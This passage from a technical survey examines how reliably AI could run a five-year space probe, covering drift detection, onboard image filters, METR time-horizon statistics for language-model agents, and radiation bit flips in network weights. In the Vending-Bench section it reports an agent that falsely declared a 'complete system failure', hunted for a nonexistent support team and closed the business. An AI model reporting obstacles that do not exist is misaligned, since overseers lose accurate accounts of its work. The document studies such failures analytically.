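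Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, also estimate error from a model's confidence. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled test inputs below it equals the model's error rate on those inputs. The share of new inputs below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate on the new data. For example, if a network misclassifies 2% of its test pictures, and 2% of all the test pictures have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 6% of the mission's pictures fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 6%. Garg and colleagues report estimates two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods.

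Another approach reweights the labelled test results to match the new mix of inputs, just as testers can correct for having tested known conditions in the wrong proportions. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that such methods commonly assume the correct answer for a given input has not changed.

Neither method suits a very reliable component. If the network made no mistakes on its test data, there are no failures to reweight, and any threshold below the lowest confidence in the test would fit. Both methods could detect a rise in the failure rate to several percent, but not a rise from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-6}$, which would make the loss of the probe likely.

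Disagreement between models can also be used to raise an alarm instead of to estimate the failure rate. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) train a network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over outputs, then draw many slightly different sets of predictions from it. Before deployment, they record the largest disagreement between any of these sets and the network's normal answers on each of many batches of familiar inputs. In operation, they repeat this on each new batch and raise an alarm if the disagreement exceeds, say, 95% of the recorded values. The method needs no training data or retraining on the device, so it could run on a small onboard computer.

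At that setting, checking one batch a day would give about 91 false alarms in five years even if nothing changed. Engineers can raise the threshold, but then they will take longer to notice real problems. Nguyen and colleagues prove that their method catches harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones, but the proof relies on certain assumptions about the shift.

Every method of this kind needs such assumptions. Garg and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary classifier, even complete knowledge of the old data and of the new inputs does not determine the accuracy, unless further assumptions fix the correct answers to the new inputs. A simplified rover shows why. Its network calls every dark patch a rock and every light patch soil. In the tests, half the patches were rocks, and 90% of the rocks and 30% of the soil patches were dark. The network was therefore wrong 20% of the time, and 60% of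 all patches were dark. Now the share of dark patches rises to 84%:

- If a dark patch is as likely to be a rock as before, and so is a light one, this is a covariate shift and the error rises to 23%.
- If rocks and soil each look the same as before but rocks now make up 90% of the patches, this is a label shift and the error falls to 12%.

The unlabelled patches are the same in both cases, so the engineers cannot calculate from them which error rate is right. Under concept drift, the error could be anything. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for methods that output a set of possible answers, and calls for an audit with labels from the new conditions. The rover's team could find out which rate is right by examining a few hundred patches, provided they are a fair sample.

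### When the filter chooses its own evidence

It is hard to get a fair sample of pictures from an onboard filter, because the network being checked decides which pictures people see. In *Orbit-AWARE*, Geng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study this problem for satellites that photograph disasters and can send only a few pictures to the ground. A filter that drifts may score important pictures too low, so that the satellite delays or deletes them, or score unimportant pictures too high, so that they use up the transmission budget. In both cases the ground loses the pictures that would have revealed the fault and helped to correct it, which Geng and colleagues call a self-blinding loop. Li and colleagues note that current onboard AI typically ties one task to one model and one platform, without monitoring or recovery over its lifetime.

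Orbit-AWARE is a proposed design for breaking the loop. The satellite always sets aside some pictures regardless of the filter's scores. Simple monitors track the inputs, the scores and the transmission queue. If they detect a possible problem, the satellite immediately protects more pictures from deletion, before anyone has confirmed that the filter is failing. An onboard AI agent then investigates and proposes what to send, while fixed rules determine which of its proposals the satellite may carry out. People on the ground label the pictures and train a new model, and the old model stays in use until the new one passes a check.

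Geng and colleagues tested the design in a simulation with 577 real satellite images of a fire in southern California. An image counted as critical if it showed at least one building with major damage or worse, and 130 images did. The satellite could send 58 images. The initial filter was trained on other disasters.

They created the drift by reordering the images, without altering them. They sorted the critical images from highest score to lowest and the others from lowest to highest, then spread both across 18 time windows. The average score of critical images fell from 0.9995 in the first window to 0.40 in the last, while that of the others rose from 0.12 to 0.9998. After the tenth window, the filter on average scored the other images higher than the critical ones.

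| Method | Critical images delivered |
|---|---|
| Orbit-AWARE | 40 |
| Rule-based loop | 35 |
| Unchanged filter | 32 |
| Unchanged filter with a fixed random share | 28 |
| Ideal selection with access to the labels | 54 |

The rule-based loop follows a preset plan some time after its monitor reports a problem. It did not react until the 17th window, while Orbit-AWARE began protecting images in the third. The method that used a fixed share of random sampling delivered fewer critical images than the unchanged filter.

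The result supports early protection only weakly, because the advantage over the rule-based loop is five images in one replay of one fire. The artificial ordering also makes the drift easy to notice, since the average score over all images climbs from about 0.32 to 0.87. A real filter could start to miss damaged buildings without any such change in its scores.

Geng and colleagues also describe a rule for admitting new models. Once at least 48 images have reached the ground, a candidate passes if its AUC on those images is no more than 0.05 below the old model's.

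| Images on the ground | Candidate's AUC minus the old model's | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 24 and 36 | not assessed | wait |
| 48 | −0.107 | reject |
| 58 | −0.033 | accept |

In a separate audit, the old model had an AUC of 0.631, the rejected candidate 0.651 and the accepted one 0.696. The rule rejected a candidate that was slightly better than the old model and accepted one that looked slightly worse on the available images. With 48 images, 33 of them critical, an AUC near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.08, so the data cannot support a tolerance as small as 0.05.

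The rule also accepted the replacement model only after all 58 images had been sent, so the replacement cannot account for any of the 40 critical images delivered. On a combined score for delivery and recovery, Orbit-AWARE beats the rule-based loop by 48.38 to 44.69, but the lead comes entirely from delivery. The recovery part of the score implies that the rule-based loop ended with a slightly better model, with an AUC of about 0.71.

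A random sample of rejected pictures is useful even without the rest of the design. If a satellite sends ten a day and people find no critical picture among them for 30 days, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rejected pictures are critical. If the true share jumped to 5%, they would have a 95% chance of finding a critical picture within six days. Sampling would help the five-year probe much less. Even if only one mistake in a thousand is fatal, its network must make no more than about one mistake in 50,000 decisions. At that rate, checking ten random pictures a day would reveal a mistake roughly every 14 years. Its engineers would have to detect mistakes another way, such as by checking the obstacles the network reports against a laser range-finder.

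## How failures accumulate in long-running language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model inside a program that repeatedly lets it use tools, read the results and choose its next step. Its earlier actions affect its later inputs, whereas the probe's classifier judges each picture on its own. An agent's mistake in the first week can therefore still cause trouble in the fourth year, even if the model's parameters are frozen. Most of the evidence on how often agents fail comes from tasks that take people minutes or hours.

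### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures how long a task an agent can complete. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it would complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. The agent then makes several attempts at each task, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. In a research note on its statistics, METR (2026) gives the chance of success on a task of length $t$ as

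$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

METR's measurements up to May 2026 use a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

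A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, the probe's 2.63 million decisions are a very short task repeated 2.63 million times. A time horizon would be more relevant to an agent that managed the whole mission and had to deal with the consequences of its earlier choices, but METR's longest tasks take a person less than a working week.

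The tasks are also tidier than most missions, since each is self-contained and has a result that a program can check. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, reports that agents struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to search for relevant information.

### Ord's constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant failure rate for each minute a person would need for the task. If $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

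$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

so the 50% horizon is a half-life, and success halves with each further half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would happen if a task were a chain of steps that all had to succeed, and the agent could not recover from a failed one.

Under the model, the half-life determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5=0.322$ times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered this ratio of 0.25 close enough to the prediction, given the noise. But the other agents' ratios were also low. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter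 than 50% horizons, which gives ratios of 0.17 to 0.25.

A constant failure rate fits Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. On METR's original suite, the model's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With the same 50% horizon, a constant failure rate would have given an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

Some of this gap comes from the way METR fitted its curves. Until March 2026, a mistake made all the curves too shallow, which lowered 80% horizons and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. The Opus 4.5 figures date from before METR corrected it. Occasional failures on trivial tasks also flatten the curve. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon rose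 from about 0.10 to more than 0.2.

METR also tried to correct for errors in the human times. Its eight adjusted pairs of estimates for Opus 4.6 give ratios between 0.17 and 0.23. The ratio of 0.09 therefore probably exaggerates the problem, but the adjusted ratios are all still below 0.32.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

A low ratio is compatible with a constant failure rate on each task. If an agent had a half-life of 18 hours on the easier 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the harder 40%, whatever their length, it would succeed at about 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, as Opus 4.5 does. Its average success rate would drop quickly at first as it failed more of the hard tasks. By 4 hours 49 minutes it would fail nearly all of them, and any further decline would come from the easy tasks, where failures build up slowly. The overall failure rate per hour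 would therefore fall as tasks got longer, even though it was constant within each task.

Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper, and METR's data show that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find that in 83% of all sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. The figure would be about 60% if task length alone determined the chance of success and the runs were independent.

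However, this defence makes the model less useful for planning a mission. If an agent's half-life is 18 hours on some tasks and 30 minutes on others, engineers need to know which kind of task their mission resembles, and they cannot learn this from the average horizon.

Hamilton (2026) tested whether the failure rate is constant by fitting a Weibull curve, $S(t)=\exp(-(t/s)^k)$, to METR's data. The rate is constant if $k=1$, falls as the task goes on if $k<1$ and rises if $k>1$. The fitted $k$ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this as evidence that agents' failure rates fall during a task.

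He may have conceded too much, because Hamilton's result shows that the average failure rate falls but cannot show how the rate changes within a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curve is exactly an average of curves with constant failure rates whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Tasks with rising failure rates can also produce the same curve if their difficulty varies enough.

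### What repeated runs reveal

Repeated attempts at the same task can show whether an agent's failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant, the agent is as likely to succeed twice in a row as it is to succeed once at a task of the same kind that is twice as long. This holds for both easy and hard tasks, so it also holds for their average, provided that the mix of difficulty does not change with length. If the failure rate rises during a task, the second half of the longer task is riskier than the first, so two successes at the shorter task are more likely than one at the longer task. If the rate falls, they are less likely.

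Zhao applies this test to METR's records. For the typical leading model, succeeding twice at a task was as likely as succeeding once at a task about 1.3 times as long in the original suite and 1.4 times as long in the newer one. If the failure rate were constant, the longer task would be twice as long, so these results suggest that the failure rate rises during a task, as it would if errors compounded. Zhao also cites a study by Merlet Echavarría in which requiring four runs all to succeed made the 50% horizon about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, rather than the four times expected with a constant failure rate.

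The evidence for a rising rate is weaker than the evidence against a falling one. Runs launched together may fail for a shared reason, such as a broken server, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Zhao therefore repeats the test with runs from different batches. All five leading models in the original suite still show a rising rate, but only three of five do in the newer suite. When Zhao uses all runs but keeps only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models in the newer suite clearly shows a rising rate. No model clearly shows a falling rate in any of the main analyses.

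Task difficulty could also explain the apparent rise. A task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent, even if the agent doesn't become less reliable as it works. Zhao concludes that only experiments with the same task at several lengths can separate the two explanations.

On a mission, retrying a failed task may help less than an agent's average success rate suggests, because the agent often gets the same result on each run. GPT-5 succeeded at about half of the tasks near its horizon. If it also succeeded half the time on average in the third of those tasks with mixed results, a second attempt after a failure would succeed at most one time in six.

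### Agents in long simulations

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) directly measures agents at different task lengths, using 10,664 recorded runs. It compares how well a geometric decline, a straight-line decline and a sudden drop at some threshold fit the success rates. The geometric decline, which corresponds to a constant chance of failure at each step, fits best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. This supports Ord's original idea, although the comparison did not include a gradually falling failure rate.

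The other eight combinations are more worrying for a long mission. Some strong models stayed almost perfect up to a critical length and then began to fail. Engineers who tested such an agent only below that length would see no sign of the later failures. The type of task also mattered almost as much as the model, so a decline measured on one type may not apply to another.

Other simulations give the agent a business to run. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, an agent manages a vending machine. It orders stock by email, keeps track of sales and tells a second agent to do the physical work. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still running the business competently after more than 1,400 messages. It tracked daily sales, noticed that they peaked at weekends and cut an order to fit its budget.

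The same model's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent assumed that its orders had arrived when they had not, so its instructions to restock the machine failed. Instead of waiting for the delivery, it searched the web for emergency contacts, looked for a support team that did not exist and finally announced that it was closing the business because of "complete system failure". Nothing in the simulated business had broken down, but the agent never recovered from its original misunderstanding.

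Both runs used the same frozen model. Language models are usually set to generate text with some randomness, and a small early difference can change the rest of a long run. One successful rehearsal is therefore weak evidence that the next run will succeed, just as one clean five-year mission was weak evidence about the classifier's next mission.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and newer ones may avoid this mistake. But *AutoVend* (2026) suggests that long routine operations remain difficult. Its agents supply a network of vending machines from a shared warehouse, and each delivery costs money and takes time. Four of the five agents earned less than a simple program with fixed rules for controlling stock. That is less serious than a breakdown, but it is a reason to leave routine work on a probe to fixed rules where engineers can write them.

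### From hours to five years

If an agent had a constant failure rate, 95% reliability over a five-year mission would require a half-life of

$$T_{50}=5\ \text{years}\times\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.95}\approx 68\ \text{years}.$$

This is about 37,000 times 16 hours, the length above which METR calls measurements with the 228-task suite unreliable. The calculation also treats five years of flight as five years of continuous human work, which could be very inaccurate for a probe that spends most of its time waiting.

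The answer depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In the table, METR's curve and the falling rate both use an 80% horizon one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon, a ratio typical of the early measurements. The rising rate uses $k=2$, close to Zhao's typical estimate for leading models in the newer suite.

| Assumed curve | 50% horizon needed for 95% over five years | 95% horizon if the 50% horizon is 16 hours |
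|---|---|---|
| Rising failure rate | 18 years | 4 hours 21 minutes |
| Constant failure rate | 68 years | 71 minutes |
| METR's curve | 153 years | 31 minutes |
| Falling failure rate | 202 years | 24 minutes |

METR's data cannot show which row is right. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* says the dataset is too small to measure horizons at 95% success with confidence, and METR does not report them at 99% because measuring them would require many more very short tasks. Hamilton finds that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit about equally well, each fitting better for seven models. But Ord notes that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter under the Weibull curve, and calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

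Even the 50% horizons are uncertain for the best agents, because too few tasks are hard enough to show where they fail. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) switched to its larger suite, Opus 4.5's estimate rose by 11% and GPT-5's by 55%.

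METR last updated its measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn in their title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. Some abilities continue to improve exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

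The lengths of the new tasks also depend partly on judgement. In the older suite, METR found that about 80% of its length estimates were within a factor of four of the true value.

Progress on these tests may also be a poor guide to progress in practical work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's own research grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

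If 50% horizons doubled every four months, the rate Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart, they would grow from 16 hours to 68 years in about five years. This projection assumes 15 more doublings, and that the time a task takes people continues to track its difficulty for agents at lengths nobody has tested. Nguyen and Fithian find that the relationship is uneven even within the existing suite. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. They see no reason to assume that much longer tasks would follow the same line.

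A real mission could be harder for an agent than the extrapolation suggests, because its memory fills with old errors or because it passes a critical length that no test reached. It could also be easier, because much of the work is repetitive and engineers can limit how far mistakes spread. For example, they could restart the agent every day from a clean state and give it only a checked summary of the spacecraft's condition. The mission would then consist of 1,826 one-day tasks, and 95% reliability over the whole mission would allow a fatal failure on about one day in 36,000. Engineers could test this in simulation without extrapolating from a time horizon, but for 95% confidence they would still need 59 missions, or about 108,000 simulated days, without a fatal failure. The agent would also lose anything it had learned about its surroundings that the summary left out.

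## Radiation and memory faults in neural networks

The estimates so far assume that the hardware keeps running the network as tested. In space, energetic particles flip bits in the memory that holds the network's parameters and disturb the circuits that use them. A probe can therefore fail even if its network would have classified every picture correctly without these faults.

### From a flipped bit to a wrong output

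An energetic particle leaves a trail of electric charge as it passes through a chip. If a memory cell collects enough of that charge, its bit changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, which engineers call a single-event upset. The cell still works, but the bit stays wrong until something writes to it again.

Radiation can flip a bit in a weight, one of the parameters by which a probe's neural network multiplies its inputs. When processing the next picture, the network then multiplies by the wrong number and passes a wrong sum to the next layer. Later layers often offset the error enough that the same answer still scores highest. If they don't, the network gives a wrong answer, such as detecting a rock that isn't there, and it may repeat the error for every similar picture.

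The size of the error depends on which bit flipped. A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit $s$, eight exponent bits that encode $e$, and 23 mantissa bits $m$, which together give the value

$$(-1)^s\times 1.m\times 2^{\,e-127}.$$

In an example from *Machine Learning in Space* (Lange, Fontana and colleagues, 2024), flipping one exponent bit turns a weight of about 12.4 into about 53 billion, because it adds 32 to the exponent. Flipping the last mantissa bit would change the same weight by only about 0.000001. If an exponent bit changes from 1 to 0, the weight shrinks towards zero, which usually does less harm than a huge value.

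Many onboard networks store their weights as 8-bit integers, so a single bit flip can change a weight by at most half its range. Flips in the top bits still do the most damage. In *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, Ma and Bloom (2026) simulated single flips in six small networks and attributed 56% of the damage to the top bit, 32% to the next one and 13% to the other six combined.

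A fault in control logic can affect the whole chip, because control circuits direct its data and instructions, whereas a wrong weight affects only the calculations that use it. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) describes a fault-tolerant chip for satellites and notes that one fault in a scheduler can spread to many processing elements. The chip may also hang or crash. Reloading the weights will not free a stuck controller, so the spacecraft has to reset it.

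### Upsets, dose and permanent damage

Rewriting the memory or resetting the chip removes an upset. Accumulated dose causes lasting damage, as charge slowly builds up in the chip's insulating layers and degrades it over the years. A single particle can also cause lasting damage through latch-up, in which it triggers a high current that may overheat the circuit. Lange and colleagues' industry partners say this is rare in space missions.

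In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Trillium data-centre chips in a proton beam. They estimate a dose of about 750 rad over five years in a well-shielded low orbit. The attached memory showed irregularities from 2,000 rad, but all other tests still ran correctly at 15,000 rad, the highest dose they tried. Some commercial parts have less margin. Lange and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia's Jetson Nano, a small computer used on some satellites, would last at most two years in low orbit. On a five-year mission it would probably fail from accumulated dose, even if engineers handled upsets well.

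Radiation also degrades image sensors by raising their dark current, the signal they produce without light. This changes the network's inputs, so it is a form of input drift, like changes in the lens or terrain, even though radiation causes it.

### The failure rate from flipped bits

For upsets in stored weights, the failure rate is

$$h_{\text{hw}} = N\,u\,f,$$

where $N$ is the number of stored bits, $u$ the number of upsets per bit per day, and $f$ the fraction of flips that cause a failure that matters to the mission.

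Suppose the probe's network has ten million 8-bit weights, or $8\times10^7$ bits, with $u=10^{-7}$ and $f=0.001$. On average, eight bits flip a day, causing 0.008 failures a day, or about 15 in five years. The chance of no failures in that time is about one in two million. The engineers would have to cut the failure rate by a factor of about 285 to fit the probe's whole allowance of 0.05 expected failures, which would leave none of it for the network's own mistakes.

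The result depends heavily on $u$, for which published values differ enormously:

| Upsets per bit per day | Where the value comes from | Flips in five years | Failures if $f=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{-10}$ | low orbit, *Safe-NEureka* | 73 | 0.07 |
| $4.66\times10^{-9}$ | geostationary orbit, quiet sun, *Safe-NEureka* | 680 | 0.7 |
| $10^{-7}$ | illustrative case | 14,600 | 15 |
| $10^{-6}$ | low orbit, Ma and Bloom | 146,000 | 146 |

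The two values for low orbit differ by a factor of 2,000, so engineers need a measurement for their own memory chip, orbit and shielding. The rate also changes over time, and *Safe-NEureka* gives a value of up to $10^{-2}$ during extreme solar events in geostationary orbit. One hour at that rate would flip about 33,000 of the probe's bits, more than twice as many as would flip in five years in the illustrative case.

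The harmful fraction $f$ depends on the share of memory bits in use, the share of flips in those bits that change an output, and the share of those wrong outputs that harm the mission. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), a neutron-beam test of a network whose units communicate by pulses, only 3.9% of the memory bits were relevant to the configuration tested. Engineers who count only the bits in use as $N$ must also calculate $f$ from those bits alone, or they will count the same reduction twice.

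$f$ also depends on how long a flip remains. Suppose a flip makes the network wrong on one picture in 10,000 that it used to get right. If the spacecraft rewrites the weights every day, the flip lasts half a day on average, or 720 decisions, and has a 7% chance of causing any mistakes. Without rewrites, the average flip lasts half the mission and causes about 130 mistakes.

### Error correction and rewriting

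Flips that nobody removes accumulate. Let $\delta$ be the average increase in the failure probability per decision from one flip, $K$ the number of decisions per day and $T$ the length of the mission in days. After $t$ days the memory contains about $Nut$ flips. As long as their effects simply add up, the expected number of extra wrong decisions is

$$\int_0^T K\,N\,u\,\delta\,t\,dt=\tfrac12\,K\,N\,u\,\delta\,T^2.$$

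The total number of mistakes grows with the square of the mission length $T$, so doubling the length quadruples the total. If the spacecraft rewrites the weights from a protected copy every $\tau$ days, the total grows with $T\tau$ instead of $T^2$. Over five years, daily rewriting cuts the total by a factor of about 1,800.

Rewriting the stored data does little against a bit flip that ruins the next decision, because the damage occurs before the rewrite. Error-correcting memory can prevent that damage by repairing the data as the processor reads them. A common code, SECDED, adds eight check bits to every 64-bit word of data, which lets it correct one flipped bit per word and detect two.

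With this code, the probe's 80 million bits fill 1.25 million words of 72 bits each. If flips are independent and the memory is never rewritten, about 106 words will have two or more flips after five years. Daily rewriting reduces the expected number over the whole mission to 0.06. The system must deliberately write the corrected data back, because some memories correct the data they deliver without repairing the stored word. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes such a chip, which reported a corrected error at the same address in nine separate test blocks.

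One particle can hit several neighbouring cells, so flips are not always independent. Ma and Bloom assume that a strike flips 2.65 bits on average and that a third of strikes flip more than one. The probe's 14,600 flips would then come from about 5,500 strikes, of which about 1,800 would flip several bits. If the neighbouring cells belong to the same word, the code can't correct them, and rewriting the memory more often doesn't help. If the same fraction of flipped bits is harmful, these bursts would account for 11 of the 15 failures. The code would detect two-bit bursts, so the spacecraft could reload those words, but the code can treat a longer burst as a single flip and change the wrong bit. Designers therefore interleave the memory by assigning neighbouring cells to different words.

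Neither measure protects a calculation in progress or the control logic. Running three copies and taking a vote covers some of those faults.

Another option is to store each weight as the electrical resistance of a memristor, a kind of memory that radiation rarely flips. *Memristor-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (Rudge, Dold and colleagues, 2025) cites a space flight in which one type of memristor resisted upsets. But the stored values are noisy and can drift even without radiation, and the surrounding circuits may still need protection. In the paper's simulations, a network that steers a spacecraft performed well at first but was very sensitive to drift and faulty devices. Averaging repeated readings and spreading each weight over several memristors reduced its error from 0.02 to 0.01, compared with 0.003 to 0.005 on ordinary hardware.

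### Fault injection in software

Engineers can estimate $f$ by fault injection, which means deliberately introducing faults. They flip a random bit in the stored network, run the damaged network on test images and compare its answers with those of the undamaged one. If ten of 10,000 random flips are harmful, the estimate is 0.001, with a 95% interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Running more trials narrows the interval and takes little computation. The experiment does not measure $u$, and it covers only the faults that the software can imitate.

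Researchers inject faults at different levels. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) injects them in the deep-learning library, a method that is fast and works for any hardware but is less accurate. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (2024) compares injection at application level with injection into a graphics processor's individual instructions, in this case to imitate permanent faults. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) uses instruction-level injection on large language models. Instruction-level injection still cannot reach much of the control hardware.

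Lange and colleagues ran their 2024 experiments entirely in software. They first tried two existing fault-injection tools, but one had no usable instructions for this purpose and the other stopped with errors they couldn't resolve. They then altered the weights directly in three networks that mark clouds in satellite pictures and label about 89% of the test data correctly. In each trial they flipped one exponent, mantissa or sign bit in one of the 44 layers, ran the network on 50 pictures, and repeated this 50 times.

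Most flips had a negligible effect. Exponent flips did the most harm, mainly in the first and last layers. Sign flips mattered much less and only in the first layers, and mantissa flips sometimes improved the result slightly. These results contradict claims that any flip is devastating, but 50 trials are too few to find rare disasters. If flips were harmful 6% of the time, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no harm in 50 trials, and the illustrative $f$ is 60 times smaller than 6%.

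Tests of single flips also reveal little about what happens as flips accumulate. Lange and colleagues cite an experiment by Haser and Förstner in which a network that reads handwritten digits dropped to the accuracy of a coin toss after 700 flips. Their industry partners consider so much corruption unlikely. At eight flips a day, however, the probe's memory would collect 700 flips in three months if nobody rewrote it. Those flips would probably do less harm than in the experiment because they would be spread over ten million weights.

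### Particle-beam tests

In a beam test, engineers run the real computer in a stream of particles and count what goes wrong. Dividing the number of events by the fluence (particles per square centimetre) gives the cross-section, and multiplying this by the particle flux expected on the mission gives an event rate. The test exposes every circuit the beam reaches, including those where nobody thought to inject a fault. But it usually doesn't show which circuit was responsible, and because beam time is scarce, the counts are often tiny.

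The precision of a measured error rate depends on which errors the engineers count. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* counted 492 flipped bits, enough to determine the flip rate to within about 9%. Memon and colleagues counted wrong answers and crashes instead. They saw only two episodes of wrong answers, so the upper end of their 95% interval for that rate is about 30 times the lower end.

Memon and colleagues ran a small image classifier on a commercial circuit board in a proton beam, reloading the network after every 100 pictures. In one block, the classifier got the first 61 pictures right and then called the next 39 "bird", although none of the test pictures showed a bird. Only a comparison with the correct answers exposed the fault. The program kept running at its normal pace, the system log contained no related error, and the power readings were normal. A memory test just before the block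 had also found nothing.

The scheduled reload ended the episode after 39 errors, but without it the episode could have lasted longer. If the probe reloaded its network once a day, a fault like this could spoil up to 1,440 decisions in a row. Memon and colleagues rightly count the episode as one event, since one corrupted state caused all 39 errors. But the length of an episode matters to the mission as much as the number of episodes, because a long run of mistakes is harder to survive than a single one.

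Memon and colleagues kept verified answers for only 62 of the 92 blocks in the test, and the records were least complete at the beam energies where the wrong answers occurred. All nine events, including seven crashes or hangs, happened with a wide beam that also hit the external memory and other parts of the board, rather than with a narrow beam aimed at the main chip. The parts outside the main chip may have caused the events, but so may accumulated radiation, because the wide-beam runs came later, when the board had already absorbed more.

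Google tested a much larger system, a data-centre chip running a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The system produced about one silent error per 17 rad. A five-year dose of 750 rad would cause about 44 silent errors, along with three or four crashes of the host computer. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that, at one inference per second, about one inference in three million would fail, and they call this rate probably acceptable.

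If one silent error in a thousand were fatal, the same chip's 44 errors would mean 0.044 expected fatal failures, most of the probe's allowance of about 0.05. This estimate also assumes that each error spoils only one decision. The run of "bird" answers is a reason to doubt that assumption, which could not be checked in Google's test because the transformer workload stopped at the first significant error.

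The two tests can be compared only roughly. By Google's figures, 750 rad corresponds to about $5.9\times10^9$ protons per square centimetre. At the rates Memon and colleagues measured with the wide beam, their board would have about one episode of wrong answers and two crashes or hangs over five years. With so few events, the number of wrong-answer episodes could be anywhere from 0.1 to 3.5. Both conversions also treat the beam as equivalent to the mixture of particles in orbit, which it only approximates.

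Direct evidence from orbit is weaker still. A data recorder on NASA's Orbview-2 mission had more than 200 bit flips a day, but that count doesn't show how often a neural network would fail. Lange and colleagues reviewed 63 papers on machine learning for satellites and found seven with tests in orbit. None of the seven compared the results with a network shielded from radiation, so none could isolate radiation's effect. Engineers on future missions could do so without labels by running an identical copy of the frozen network on the ground with some of the satellite's pictures and comparing the outputs.

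### A network that repairs its own weights

Ma and Bloom propose a software repair for cheap computers without error-correcting memory. During training, they push each row of weights towards a shape that 32 smooth cosine curves can reproduce. A flipped bit then usually causes a spike that the curves can't reproduce. Before using a row, the program looks for these spikes and replaces the suspect weights with values calculated from the others. The program needs no spare copy of the weights because it can recalculate the curves at any time.

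Ma and Bloom tested this only in simulation, on six networks with 18,000 to 70,000 parameters that predict quantities such as house prices or the remaining life of an engine. They flipped bursts of neighbouring bits in the stored 8-bit weights and biases, but did not simulate faults in control logic or in calculations in progress. The baselines included an unprotected network, interleaved SECDED and their own versions of two published radiation-hardened designs. The table shows how many times more flipped bits a network tolerated than an unprotected one, as a median over the six tasks.

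| Permitted rise in prediction error | SECDED | Self-healing network |
|---|---|---|
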